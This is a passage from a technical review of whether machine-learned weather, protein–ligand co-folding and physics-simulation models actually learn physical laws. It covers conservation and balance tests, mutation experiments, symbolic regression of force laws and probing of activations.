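| Drift in water, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | no data |
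| Drift in energy, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 | no data |

Only FuXi's wind and pressure departed far from geostrophic balance. Its excess geostrophic mismatch was already 4.9 metres per second after 12 hours and kept growing. FuXi also had too much energy at the finest scales, which Kasteleyn and colleagues tentatively attribute to noise at individual grid points, much like the 10-centimetre errors above. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather stayed within about 2 metres per second of the reference, so not all learned weather models have trouble with geostrophic balance.

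The negative hydrostatic values mean that the forecasts are more balanced than ERA5, as expected from blurring. The effect is small, since GraphCast's value of −19.45 corresponds to about 0.13 kelvin in the layer's mean temperature. GraphCast's loss of fine detail is much larger, as its effective resolution worsened from 320 kilometres at 12 hours to 1,127 kilometres at day ten.

The training objective seems to cause most of this blurring. Garg and colleagues ran ten learned models and found that every architecture trained on squared error lost fine-scale energy. They also cite an experiment by Subich and colleagues, who kept the same GraphCast network and data but changed the loss function, which improved the effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. A blurred forecast is weak evidence that a network can't represent small-scale dynamics, because the training rewarded it for leaving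 them out.

The mass of dry air provides the closest thing here to an exact conservation test, because the atmosphere gains or loses practically none in ten days. GraphCast loses enough over that time to lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals. NeuralGCM's drift is close to zero, but Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated it with surface pressure from ERA5, which determines nearly all of the total, so the result is weak evidence about the model. When Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026), in *WIND*, forced their own weather model to keep dry-air mass constant, its ordinary accuracy scores over 14 days hardly changed.

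### A storm at fine resolution

False slopes matter much more on a fine grid. Norway's weather service developed Bris, a learned model whose grid spacing is 2.5 kilometres in and around the Nordic region and coarser elsewhere. Pasquini and colleagues tested Bris on Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. They compared Bris with MEPS, a physics-based model on the same fine grid, and with the analysis, the best estimate of the actual weather from observations and a short forecast.

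Bris did well by the usual measures. Its wind errors were lower than MEPS's, though its pressure errors were mostly higher. Its six-hour forecast placed the storm's centre 17 kilometres from the position in the analysis, compared with 14 for MEPS. Bris underestimated the strongest wind, at 23.5 metres per second instead of 26.4.

Pasquini and colleagues then compared the wind with its geostrophic value, using only places where the air was neither curving nor changing speed much. The departures in Bris were far larger than those in MEPS and the analysis, which agreed closely with each other, and they grew with the length of the forecast. Bris also failed a test of the continuity equation:

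∂ω/∂p = −(∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and ω is the vertical motion, measured as a change in pressure. The equation says that air must rise or sink where the horizontal winds converge or spread apart. The two sides matched well in MEPS and the analysis. In Bris, the match disappeared at small scales.

Averaging the fields over squares of 13 by 13 grid points, about 32 kilometres across, removed most of the geostrophic excess. Bris was trained on 43 years of global data at a spacing of 31 kilometres but only 3.3 years at 2.5 kilometres, so the balance held at roughly the scale for which the model had decades of examples. Pasquini and colleagues suggest the shortage of fine-scale training data as one possible cause of the noise, along with the network's irregular internal mesh, but they did not isolate the cause.

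Near the storm's centre, Pasquini and colleagues tested the gradient-wind balance, which also includes the centrifugal force of the curving air, after fitting a smooth surface to the geopotential to remove the noise. Departures from this balance mostly stayed within 5 metres per second in Bris, but were up to three times as large in MEPS and the analysis. Bris was therefore too unbalanced at the smallest scales and too balanced around the storm. They conclude that its output is unsuitable for studying how physical processes unfold, because imbalances drive those processes. Their evidence on balances comes from a single storm, although the noise appeared at every time and in every variable they examined.

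### Scoring against an imperfect reference

The ERA5 reanalysis does not strictly conserve mass or energy. Whenever it takes in new observations, it adjusts its estimate of the atmosphere to fit them, which adds or removes a little air, water and energy. A model therefore cannot both reproduce ERA5 perfectly and obey the conservation laws perfectly.

Kasteleyn and colleagues deal with this by subtracting ERA5's own trends in water and energy, so a score of zero means agreement with ERA5, not conservation. This helps explain why IFS HRES, which solves the equations of motion, has a larger energy drift in the table than GraphCast. The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. When they compared how quickly temperature falls with height, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM matched ERA5 better than IFS HRES did, but IFS HRES matched ECMWF's own analysis better than the learned models did.

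*ExtremePhysBench* has a similar problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six learned models and GFS, the physics-based American forecast, on 820 extreme events from 2022 to 2025 (314 episodes of heat, 106 of cold, 275 of heavy precipitation and 125 tropical cyclones). For each forecast, they computed physical diagnostics from a set of 25, such as moisture convergence or the warmth of a cyclone's core, and compared them with the same diagnostics in ERA5. An error E gives a score of 100 × exp(−(E/S)²), where S is a fixed scale for that diagnostic.

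| System | Overall physics score |
|---|---|
| FengWu | 46.0 |
| Aurora | 42.6 |
| GraphCast | 42.4 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.1 |
| SFNO | 38.0 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.5 |
| GFS | 26.8 |

GFS came last, although it is the only one of the seven that solves the equations of motion. One reason is that the learned models started from ERA5, while GFS started from its own analysis. Scoring GFS against its own analyses raised its result to 30.3, which was still the lowest. The other reason is that the score depends on where a forecast places weather features. If a forecast puts a front 200 kilometres too far east, its diagnostics will differ from ERA5's even if it obeys every physical law. Wang and colleagues lined up the features before comparing them only for tropical cyclones, where they matched the storm centres. The physics ranking also closely follows the ordinary accuracy ranking, with a correlation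 of 0.89. These scores measure how accurately a forecast reproduces physical structures, and they can't show which system obeys the laws best.

The diagnostics can still reveal errors that do not show up in ordinary scores. For tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10 per cent on each of 15 standard error measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. In one heat event, Aurora's errors were 26 per cent larger than those of FourCastNet 3, but Aurora had the better physics score, 59.0 against 46.1.

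### The butterfly effect and the flow of energy

Weather models can also be tested on how they respond to a small disturbance, because the atmosphere's response is known. A tiny disturbance first grows very quickly at small scales, mainly through convection, the rising of warm air, and then spreads to larger scales. The smaller the disturbance, the faster its initial growth. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how much improving the starting data can extend a forecast.

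In 2023, Selz and Craig ran Pangu-Weather from slightly different starting conditions and found that the differences between its forecasts did not show the expected rapid early growth. In 2026 they reported the same failure in other learned models, including Aurora. All of these models produce a single forecast from a given starting state. Newer probabilistic models use random noise to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of likely outcomes.

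Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of these newer models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. They ran 50 forecasts per model from 26 June 2021 and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They measured spread as the variance of the wind among the forecasts at each length scale.

In all four models, the peak of the spread moved towards larger scales over time, as it should. At wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres or more, the models that began with less spread than the physics-based ensemble caught up within about 12 hours. This is an improvement on the earlier models, whose spread shifted in ways inconsistent with the butterfly effect.

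The evidence at small scales is thinner. At a wavelength of 400 kilometres, the physics-based ensemble started at its maximum spread. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS started at about the same level and stayed there. Injected noise can bring a model directly to that level, so their results don't establish whether they would amplify a tiny disturbance. Only NeuralGCM started low enough to test this, with less than a tenth of that spread, and its spread did not grow to the expected level. Chen and colleagues suggest that its coarse grid, or a training objective that ignored the finest scales, may be the cause.

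They also examined how energy moves between scales. Large-scale air flow behaves roughly like a two-dimensional fluid, in which energy passes on balance from smaller to larger eddies. Over 108 hours, the physics-based ensemble lost energy at small scales, and so did NeuralGCM, though by a different amount at each scale. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy there, and FourCastNet 3 showed no clear change apart from a false peak near 400 kilometres. But these three had more realistic amounts of small-scale energy at any given time, while NeuralGCM had too little. A model can evidently produce a realistic energy spectrum without reproducing the process that maintains it in the atmosphere.

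This part of the test is indirect, because Chen and colleagues measured changes in the energy at each scale, not the flow of energy between scales. Dissipation would also lower the energy at small scales. All their results come from one starting date, which they chose for its strong convection over North America.

### Predicting how molecules bind

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Each amino acid has a side chain, which may be large or small, charged or neutral. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, where opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form, and no two atoms can occupy the same space. A co-folding model, usually a diffusion model, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, the ligand, and predicts the positions of all the atoms in the combined structure.

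*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) reports that, on a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position in 80.5 per cent of cases, and in 93.2 per cent when researchers specified the pocket. The physics-based program AutoDock Vina reaches about 60 per cent with the pocket specified, according to Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*.

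A model could place a ligand correctly by computing the forces between atoms, or by recognising the protein and reproducing where similar ligands sit. To distinguish these two methods, Masters and colleagues destroyed the binding site and checked whether the prediction changed. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 had all trained on the structure of CDK2 with ATP bound, and all four placed ATP roughly correctly in the normal protein, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 ångström. Masters and colleagues then replaced every amino acid in contact with ATP.

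| Replacement | What physics predicts | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | ATP loses most of its attractive contacts, including positive charges that held its negative phosphates | All four kept ATP in the same binding position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | The side chains fill the pocket and push ATP out | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left ATP inside; the other two moved it but kept it close |
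| Amino acids with opposite properties | The pocket changes shape and chemistry, and most of the contacts are lost | ATP stayed in the pocket, with little change in position |

Several of the predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, another enzyme, with a drug-like ligand and a structure not in the models' training data. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed on the normal protein, but the other three models placed the ligand correctly and kept it in nearly the same position after every replacement.

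They also ran AlphaFold 3 on the 285 complexes of CASF-2016, a dataset of proteins with bound ligands. Of the ligands it placed correctly in the normal protein, more than half kept the same position after each type of replacement. Its confidence score was little help in detecting these errors. Among high-confidence predictions, 78 per cent were correct for the normal proteins, and 42 to 52 per cent still had the ligand in its original position after the replacements removed the binding site.

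These results are strong evidence of memory, but the three replacements are not equally informative. Replacing residues with glycine removes their side chains but leaves the protein's backbone, which can also hold a ligand, and an empty cavity where ATP might still fit better than anywhere else. A co-folding model also has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the real molecule would float away. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, point out that structure predictors often train only on complexes that do form, so their confidence scores are conditional on the interaction being real. The phenylalanine test avoids most of these objections because overlapping atoms are impossible even if the ligand has nowhere better to go. Masters and colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected results come from physical reasoning,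 not measurement.

The models did respond to changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues took glucose bound to an enzyme and added methyl groups one at a time. Each methyl group removes a hydrogen bond and takes up more space, so the sugar should fit less and less well. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 responded most slowly. A model that only recalled where this enzyme binds sugar would not produce this graded response.

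### The case for learned physics

Some researchers think structure predictors do learn physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins without ligands, had learned an approximate energy function. Later drug searches offer some indirect support. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes studies that looked for new ligands using either AlphaFold 2's protein shapes or experimental ones. Both approaches found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality, even though AlphaFold 2's shapes had done worse at reproducing known binding positions. One explanation is that AlphaFold 2 predicts other low-energy shapes that the protein adopts. But these searches used separate, physics-inspired software to fit the ligands, so they don't show that AlphaFold 2 computes binding forces.

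Results for co-folding point more towards memorization. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy strongly correlates with similarity to the training data, however one defines success.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) reports evidence for both views in Boltz-2, a newer co-folding model. At a given temperature, a molecule moves among many shapes, and Boltzmann's law fixes how often each occurs. A shape whose free energy is ΔF higher than another's occurs exp(−ΔF/kT) times as often, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A diffusion model also produces different shapes from different random noise, so a researcher can compare its probabilities with the physical ones.

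A shape with a probability of one in a million takes about a million runs to appear once, so Hasyim adapted transition path sampling, a method from molecular simulation. The method keeps the early steps of a run, changes the random numbers in the later steps, and accepts or rejects the new structure by a rule that favours rarely visited shapes. A correction afterwards recovers the model's original probabilities. Hasyim compared these probabilities with experiments and simulations, and checked the paths between shapes with force fields, conventional formulas for the energy of a molecule.

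The probabilities were often badly wrong. Chignolin, a designed chain of ten amino acids, spends about 45 per cent of its time unfolded in experiments, but Boltz-2 gives it a probability of only 0.0025 per cent of leaving the folded state. By Boltzmann's law, the model makes the folded state too stable by about 10 kT, or 6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps build other proteins, has an open shape in crystals with the molecule GDP. Boltz-2 came near that shape with a probability of 0.0009 per cent, although the force field gave the shape no significant energy penalty.

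Training data could explain much of this. Lu and Huang note that databases of protein structures mostly contain proteins that fold and crystallise, often at very low temperatures. A model that matched such a database would generate those shapes too often.

Hasyim also found that Boltz-2 responded correctly to a changed input. The enzyme p38α has two pockets, and the ligand 4-FPP can bind in either. When 4-FPP was the only ligand, Boltz-2 placed it in the main pocket with a probability of 99.97 per cent. When Hasyim added a second ligand that occupies the main pocket, Boltz-2 placed 4-FPP in the other one with a probability of 99.99 per cent. A force field also reproduced the energy barrier on the path out of that pocket. However, the training data included crystal structures with both of these ligand positions.

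The best evidence that the model learned physics is a half-open shape of EF-Tu without any ligand. It lies between the known closed and open shapes, and nothing in the training data resembles it. One force field has an energy minimum at exactly that shape, but a second shows only a change in the steepness of the energy curve, so the support is partial. Other intermediate and alternative shapes had weaker support. Boltz-2 gave a second position for the MEK1 ligand a probability of 7.9 per cent, but the force field had no energy minimum there. The model seems to have learned many physically plausible shapes but not their correct probabilities.

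### Observing a model and changing its inputs

Most of the weather studies examine forecasts of real weather. This shows which violations occur in practice and how large they are, but passing such a test reveals little about how a model works. Wind and pressure are nearly balanced in the training data, so a network that reproduces familiar combinations of the two will produce nearly balanced forecasts. Similarly, extending a planet's past elliptical orbit predicts its path perfectly until something disturbs the planet.

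Changing an input can show whether a model computes the physics or recalls examples, because the two lead to different predictions. Changing the contents of CDK2's binding pocket makes a large difference to where a model places ATP if it computes the forces, but little difference if it recalls ATP's position. Selz and Craig apply the same idea to weather by altering the starting conditions and comparing the growth of the disturbance with its known physical behaviour.

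The drawback of altering an input is that the right answer is often less certain. Nobody has measured where ATP goes in the mutated CDK2. Crystallographers have measured what a second ligand does in p38α, but Boltz-2 had trained on the results. Researchers can partly avoid this trade-off by using measurements made after a model's training, or limits that hold for every input, such as the rule that atoms can't overlap. Even then, a correct response doesn't show which quantities the model computes to produce it. Other researchers have begun to look for these quantities in the intermediate layers of weather models such as GraphCast.

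## Recovering equations from trained networks

To find out how a network arrives at its answers, researchers can record the numbers that enter and leave one part of it and search for a short formula that relates them. If the search returns a known law, that part of the network computes something close to the law, at least for the recorded inputs.

### How symbolic regression searches

Ordinary regression starts from an equation of a fixed form and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how the open-source program PySR does this. It stores each formula as a tree of operators, variables and constants. By default it counts them to measure the formula's length, so m/(r × r) has length 5. PySR starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 short random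 formulas and repeats these steps in each:

1. It picks 12 formulas at random and ranks them by their error on the data, with a penalty on lengths that are already common in the population.
2. It usually selects the best of the 12, and sometimes a lower-ranked one.
3. It copies the selected formula and makes a random change (a mutation), such as a new constant, a different operator or an extra branch. About one time in a hundred it instead swaps branches between two selected formulas (a crossover).
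4. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one. It may reject a mutation that makes the fit worse, and does so more often towards the end of a round.
5. After 300,000 such changes, it simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants with a standard optimiser.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x is zero, but changing the last x to y gives x × x − x × y.

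The program outputs the best formula it found at each length. Longer formulas usually fit better, so someone has to decide how much extra length to accept for a smaller error. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added length. The table shows some of their candidates for one number inside a network trained on particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along each axis, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that pulls.

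| Formula | Length | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx / r² | 8 | 31.17 |
| −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |
| (4.53m₂Δy − 1.53Δx − 15.0m₂Δx) / r² − 0.209 | 22 | 0.38 |

The rule picks the formula of length 16, which is correct. The x part of a 1/r force is proportional to Δx/r², because Δx/r gives the direction, and this formula is a mixture of the x and y parts. The rule is not always this reliable. From their list for a 1/r² force, it narrowly picks a formula that has the right power of distance but no Δx term, although a longer one has about a ninth of the error.

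A search can also use physical units to discard formulas. A formula that adds a mass to a distance is meaningless, and the only formulas that give a time from a pendulum's length L and the strength of gravity g are multiples of √(L/g). Cranmer notes that another program, AI Feynman, combines its search with this kind of dimensional analysis. The constraint is much weaker if the formula may contain a constant with units. Either Gm₁m₂/r or Gm₁m₂/r² can be a force, given suitable units for G, so dimensional analysis can't rule out either one. The numbers inside a network have no units unless the designers impose them.

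### A formula for the data or for the network

Many uses of symbolic regression involve no neural network. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) fits formulas for Mars's orbit directly to data on the planet's position. One of them gives the distance from the sun as

r = (0.0274 sin λ + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.6639)^(−1.0007)

where λ is the planet's direction. With an exponent of exactly −1, this would be an ellipse with the sun at one focus and an eccentricity of 0.093, which is right for Mars. The result is about Mars, and any network trained on the same data could still work in a different way.

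To learn about a network, researchers have to fit a formula to numbers that the network produces. If the network forecasts accurately, a formula fitted to its final output will resemble the true law of motion regardless of how the network made the forecast. A formula fitted to an intermediate quantity, such as the force between two bodies, is therefore better evidence of how the network makes its forecasts.

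### Force laws from the messages of a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues looked for such an intermediate quantity in graph networks. They simulated 4 or 8 particles in two and three dimensions, under forces that included spring forces, electric forces and attraction proportional to 1/r or 1/r², and trained networks to predict each particle's acceleration. In these networks, a message function takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called the message. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second function turns the sum into an acceleration.

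Newtonian mechanics has the same layout, because the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. The training rewarded only correct accelerations, so the messages didn't have to be forces. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already found messages equivalent to forces in simulations of gravity and springs. The 2020 study compared four versions of the network. The standard version used 100 numbers per message, and the bottleneck version used only as many as the simulated space has dimensions. The other two also had 100 numbers per message, but each added a penalty, L1 in one and KL in the other, to discourage the network from using most of them.

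| Version | Prediction error, 2D springs | Match between messages and true forces (R²), 2D springs | Force laws recovered in 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.046 | 1.000 | 8 |
| L1 penalty | 0.045 | 1.000 | 6 |
| KL penalty | 1.7 | 0.883 | 4 |

The standard network predicted as well as the bottleneck network, but the search recovered no force law from it. The standard network may still compute forces. Cranmer and colleagues examined only the two or three message numbers that varied most, so they could have missed a force spread over many.

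Their own derivation supports this reading. Suppose a network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. Call the second function g. For a particle with one neighbour, g(message) must equal the force. With two neighbours the forces add, so

g(message 1 + message 2) = g(message 1) + g(message 2)

which makes g linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force, g also has an inverse, and the message must be the force itself up to a fixed linear mixing of its components. If the message has 100 numbers, it can contain a great deal that g ignores.

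Much of the result therefore came from the architecture. It specified that particles interact in pairs and that their contributions add up, and the bottleneck version also specified the number of dimensions. If a network with these properties is accurate, its messages will almost certainly be forces. The network still had to learn from the data how the force depends on distance, mass and charge, and the formulas recovered those relationships.

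The layout also made the search practical because each function could be searched for separately. If there are a billion candidate formulas for each of two functions, searching separately means checking two billion formulas, while searching for both at once means checking 10¹⁸ combinations. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search on the raw positions of all the particles, it returned only formulas that fitted badly and made no physical sense.

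### Gravity and the masses of the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to the solar system. They used 30 years of NASA data for training and three for validation, covering 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals.

They built in more physics than the 2020 study had. Their network computes one force for each pair of bodies and applies it to the two in opposite directions, following Newton's third law. It then divides the total force on each body by an adjustable number that serves as the body's mass, following Newton's second law. The network receives only relative positions, so its output can't depend on where the solar system is, and random rotations of the training data taught it to treat all directions alike. It had to learn the force function and the masses relative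 to the sun's.

PySR tested more than a hundred million formulas against the trained force function. The highest-scoring one was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation, and the fitted G was close to the true value.

The network's learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. The largest errors were for bodies with little effect on the others, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity and can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses are hard to determine from these data. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent.

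They say that the result depended on the built-in assumptions, especially Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. The experiment shows that a network with a built-in term for force can learn the inverse-square law from real observations, but not that a network would come up with forces by itself. Vafa and colleagues got wrong force laws when they ran a similar search on their orbit-trained transformer, which has no such term.

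### Which algorithm moves an oscillator forward

Two networks can follow the same law and still compute its consequences differently. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried to identify the algorithm inside transformers trained on a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Each transformer received a series of positions x and velocities v at equal time steps Δt and predicted the next pair. Without friction, the law is

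d/dt (x, v) = A (x, v), where A = [[0, 1], [−ω², 0]]

and ω sets how fast the mass oscillates. They considered three standard numerical methods, each of which needs a different matrix:

- A linear multistep method combines recent states and their rates of change, using AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion adds higher powers, (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on, up to some limit.
- The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), includes all the powers and gives the next state exactly.

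With ω = 1, a mass that starts at rest at x = 1 should be at rest at x = −1 after a time step of half an oscillation, Δt = π. The matrix exponential gives exactly that result. A Taylor expansion up to the third power puts the mass at x = −3.93 with a velocity of 2.03, and the simplest multistep method leaves it at x = 1 with a velocity of −3.14. Steps in the training data ranged up to a whole oscillation, so the two approximate methods would often have failed badly.

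Kantamneni and colleagues developed four criteria for whether a transformer uses a quantity, starting with an easier task in which it sees pairs related by y = wx and predicts the next y. If the transformer uses w, then w should be decodable from its activations, and models in which w is easier to decode should predict better. Some activations should also encode little besides w, and replacing w in them should change the output accordingly. The last criterion is hard to meet even on this task, since setting w to 0.5 worked fully in only 4 of 25 models.

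They then applied the criteria to 25 small transformers trained on the frictionless oscillator. The first and third rows give the best R² values.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matrix is decodable from the activations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between decodability and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| The matrix accounts for the activations | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
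| Share of models that still beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The researchers computed what the activations would be if they contained only the matrix being tested, and put those values into the network. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still beat a baseline that always predicts the average, and the best errors were about ten times smaller than with the other matrices. The researchers also changed Δt or ω in the matrix before inserting it, and checked whether the predictions matched the new value. The matrix exponential again gave the best results.

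The first three rows can't show which matrix the network contains. All three matrices depend on the same two numbers, ω and Δt, so a network that contains one of them will seem to contain the others. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed this by constructing artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two matrices scored nearly as well on these as they had on the real activations. The interventions are much better evidence, although beating the average is a weak test.

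Even if the network does use this matrix, it is unclear how it obtains it. For a frictionless oscillator, the entries of e^(AΔt) are the sines and cosines of the textbook solution over one step. A network would get the same entries by fitting the best linear map from each past state to the next, without ever working out ω. Kantamneni and colleagues also don't rule out that the transformers use other methods as well. The results were much weaker with friction. The matrix exponential accounted for at most 16 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 15 per cent for the multistep method, and the researchers report no successful interventions.

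### Conserved quantities and false positives

Other researchers look for a conserved quantity instead of a law of motion. Bukowski and colleagues, for example, train a network to output one number that stays constant along each trajectory. Symbolic regression can then turn that output into a formula.

When the energy E is conserved, any function of E is conserved too, so a search for conserved quantities may return an unfamiliar but correct formula, such as one for ln E. If researchers know the energy, they can check the formula by comparing its gradient with that of E, because the gradient of any quantity that depends on the state only through E points in the same direction as E's gradient or the opposite one.

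Constants are a worse problem, because a number such as 5 never changes along any trajectory but isn't a law. Nearly constant formulas are harder to spot. The position x of a mass on a spring, swinging between −1 and 1, is not conserved, but x + 1,000 varies by only 0.07 per cent of its average, so it would pass a test that allows variation of 1 per cent.

*From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) tries to exclude such cases with three safeguards. The training loss divides the variance within trajectories by the variance between the trajectories' averages. A candidate formula must then vary by less than 1 per cent of its average along each test trajectory. Finally, its average must differ between trajectories by at least ten times as much as it fluctuates within them. The formula x + 1,000 fails this test because its average is about 1,000 on every trajectory.

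The last safeguard is the most important. Ray adds 0.0001 to the denominator of the training loss to avoid dividing by zero, so an exactly constant output still gets a perfect score on that part of the loss. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with no conserved quantity of this kind, the search found a formula that varied by only 0.028 per cent. Ray's method accepted this formula as a law when run without the last safeguard, and accepted no formula when run with it.

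Ray ran the method on nine systems and reports that it found a conserved quantity in all four that Ray classes as having one, with no false positives on the other five. But four of those five also have a conserved quantity, so finding nothing in them was a miss, and only the Lorenz system really tests for false positives. Of the four misses, a frictionless double pendulum conserves energy, and the restricted three-body problem conserves a combination of energy and angular momentum called the Jacobi integral. The other two are equations for a changing wave profile, and both conserve the profile's average height.

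Some of the accepted laws are doubtful too. Two masses connected by springs to each other and to fixed walls conserve energy, but one of the best formulas Ray reports for them is a logarithm of their total momentum. The walls keep changing that momentum, so its logarithm isn't conserved. The method's clearest success was finding the exact energy formula for the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving in a galaxy. But it fitted a polynomial directly to the trajectories, so this success isn't evidence about what a network learned. To study a learned simulator this way, researchers would have to search the simulator's own rollouts for conserved quantities.

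*Data-Driven Conservation Laws for Newtonian Systems* (Paliathanasis, 2026) avoids constants by starting from symmetries. One network learns the potential energy from data, and a second finds the symmetries of an equivalent geometric problem. Noether's theorem then gives a conserved quantity for each suitable symmetry. For a harmonic oscillator, the method found all ten expected symmetries with up to 10 per cent noise in the data. When Paliathanasis added a small term that breaks some of these symmetries, the method identified them as approximate. The method assumes that the system has a potential energy, so it can't test whether a simulator has learned to conserve anything.

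### What a recovered formula proves

A recovered formula describes part of the network only over the range of data used to fit it. Between r = 0.95 and r = 1.05, for example, 1/r² and the straight line 3 − 2r agree to within 1 per cent. At r = 2, however, 1/r² gives an attraction of 0.25 and the line gives a repulsion of 1. A researcher who used only nearly circular orbits of about the same size could not tell from the fit which of the two the network computes.

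Cranmer and colleagues compared a network with a formula recovered from it, using data outside the training range. They trained a graph network on a simulation of the universe to predict how dense the matter is around each clump of dark matter, and left out the densest fifth of the clumps. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the omitted clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. This makes the formula more useful to cosmologists, but the formula doesn't describe what the network does with those clumps. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation, which moved it further from the network.

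Several formulas can fit equally well even within the range. In the solar-system study, the formula for gravity had length 13, and a formula of length 17 predicted indistinguishable orbits. Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the search results as a short list of candidates for further experiments. When the aim is to test a network, those experiments should use inputs for which the candidates give different predictions.

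A simple formula for one component may also leave much of the network's output unexplained. In the solar-system network, the only steps after the force function are adding the forces and dividing by the mass, so a formula for the force accounts for the whole output. In the particle networks of 2020, the second function is learned too, and each formula describes a single number in the message. A direct check is to replace the component with the formula, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see whether the output stays the same. Lemos and colleagues ran a similar check when they simulated orbits with the formula and the masses the network had learned. These orbits were more accurate than the network's own, so the network had only approximated Newton's law.

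Researchers knew where to look for a force in these graph networks because they had designed a part of the network to represent it. A transformer has no such part, so researchers first have to find out whether its activations contain the quantity.

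## Finding physical quantities in a model's activations

Researchers can look for a physical quantity in the activations of a large scientific model by fitting a probe for it, comparing the activations from two kinds of simulation, or breaking the activations into thousands of features and checking whether any match known physics.

In biology, these searches have had mixed results. Posner and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders found features in protein models that match binding sites and other known structures. In models trained on single-cell data, however, attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. A match needs controls even when the physical quantity is exactly defined.

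### Controls for a probe

A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Take vorticity, the local rate of spin in a fluid. On a grid with spacing h, it is roughly

vorticity ≈ (v_right − v_left)/2h − (u_above − u_below)/2h

where u and v are the sideways and upward velocities at the neighbouring points. This is a weighted sum of the input values, so a linear probe can read vorticity from the raw velocity field without any network. Finding it in a fluid model's activations may only mean that the model has kept its input.

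The square of the vorticity is a better target because no weighted sum of velocities gives it. If a linear probe can recover it from the activations, the network has computed something nonlinear. But a network with random weights also computes nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of those may approximate the squared vorticity. Each of the four standard controls tests a different alternative explanation for a probe's success.

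| Control | Explanation it rules out if the real probe does much better |
|---|---|
| The same kind of probe on the raw inputs | The quantity was already easy to read from the input |
| The same kind of probe with shuffled labels | The probe is flexible enough to memorise any answers |
| The same kind of probe on an untrained network | The architecture makes the quantity readable without training |

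The fourth control applies the fitted probe to out-of-distribution inputs. If the probe still works, it probably doesn't depend on a coincidence in the data used to fit it. A force probe fitted only on circular orbits of one size would fail this test.

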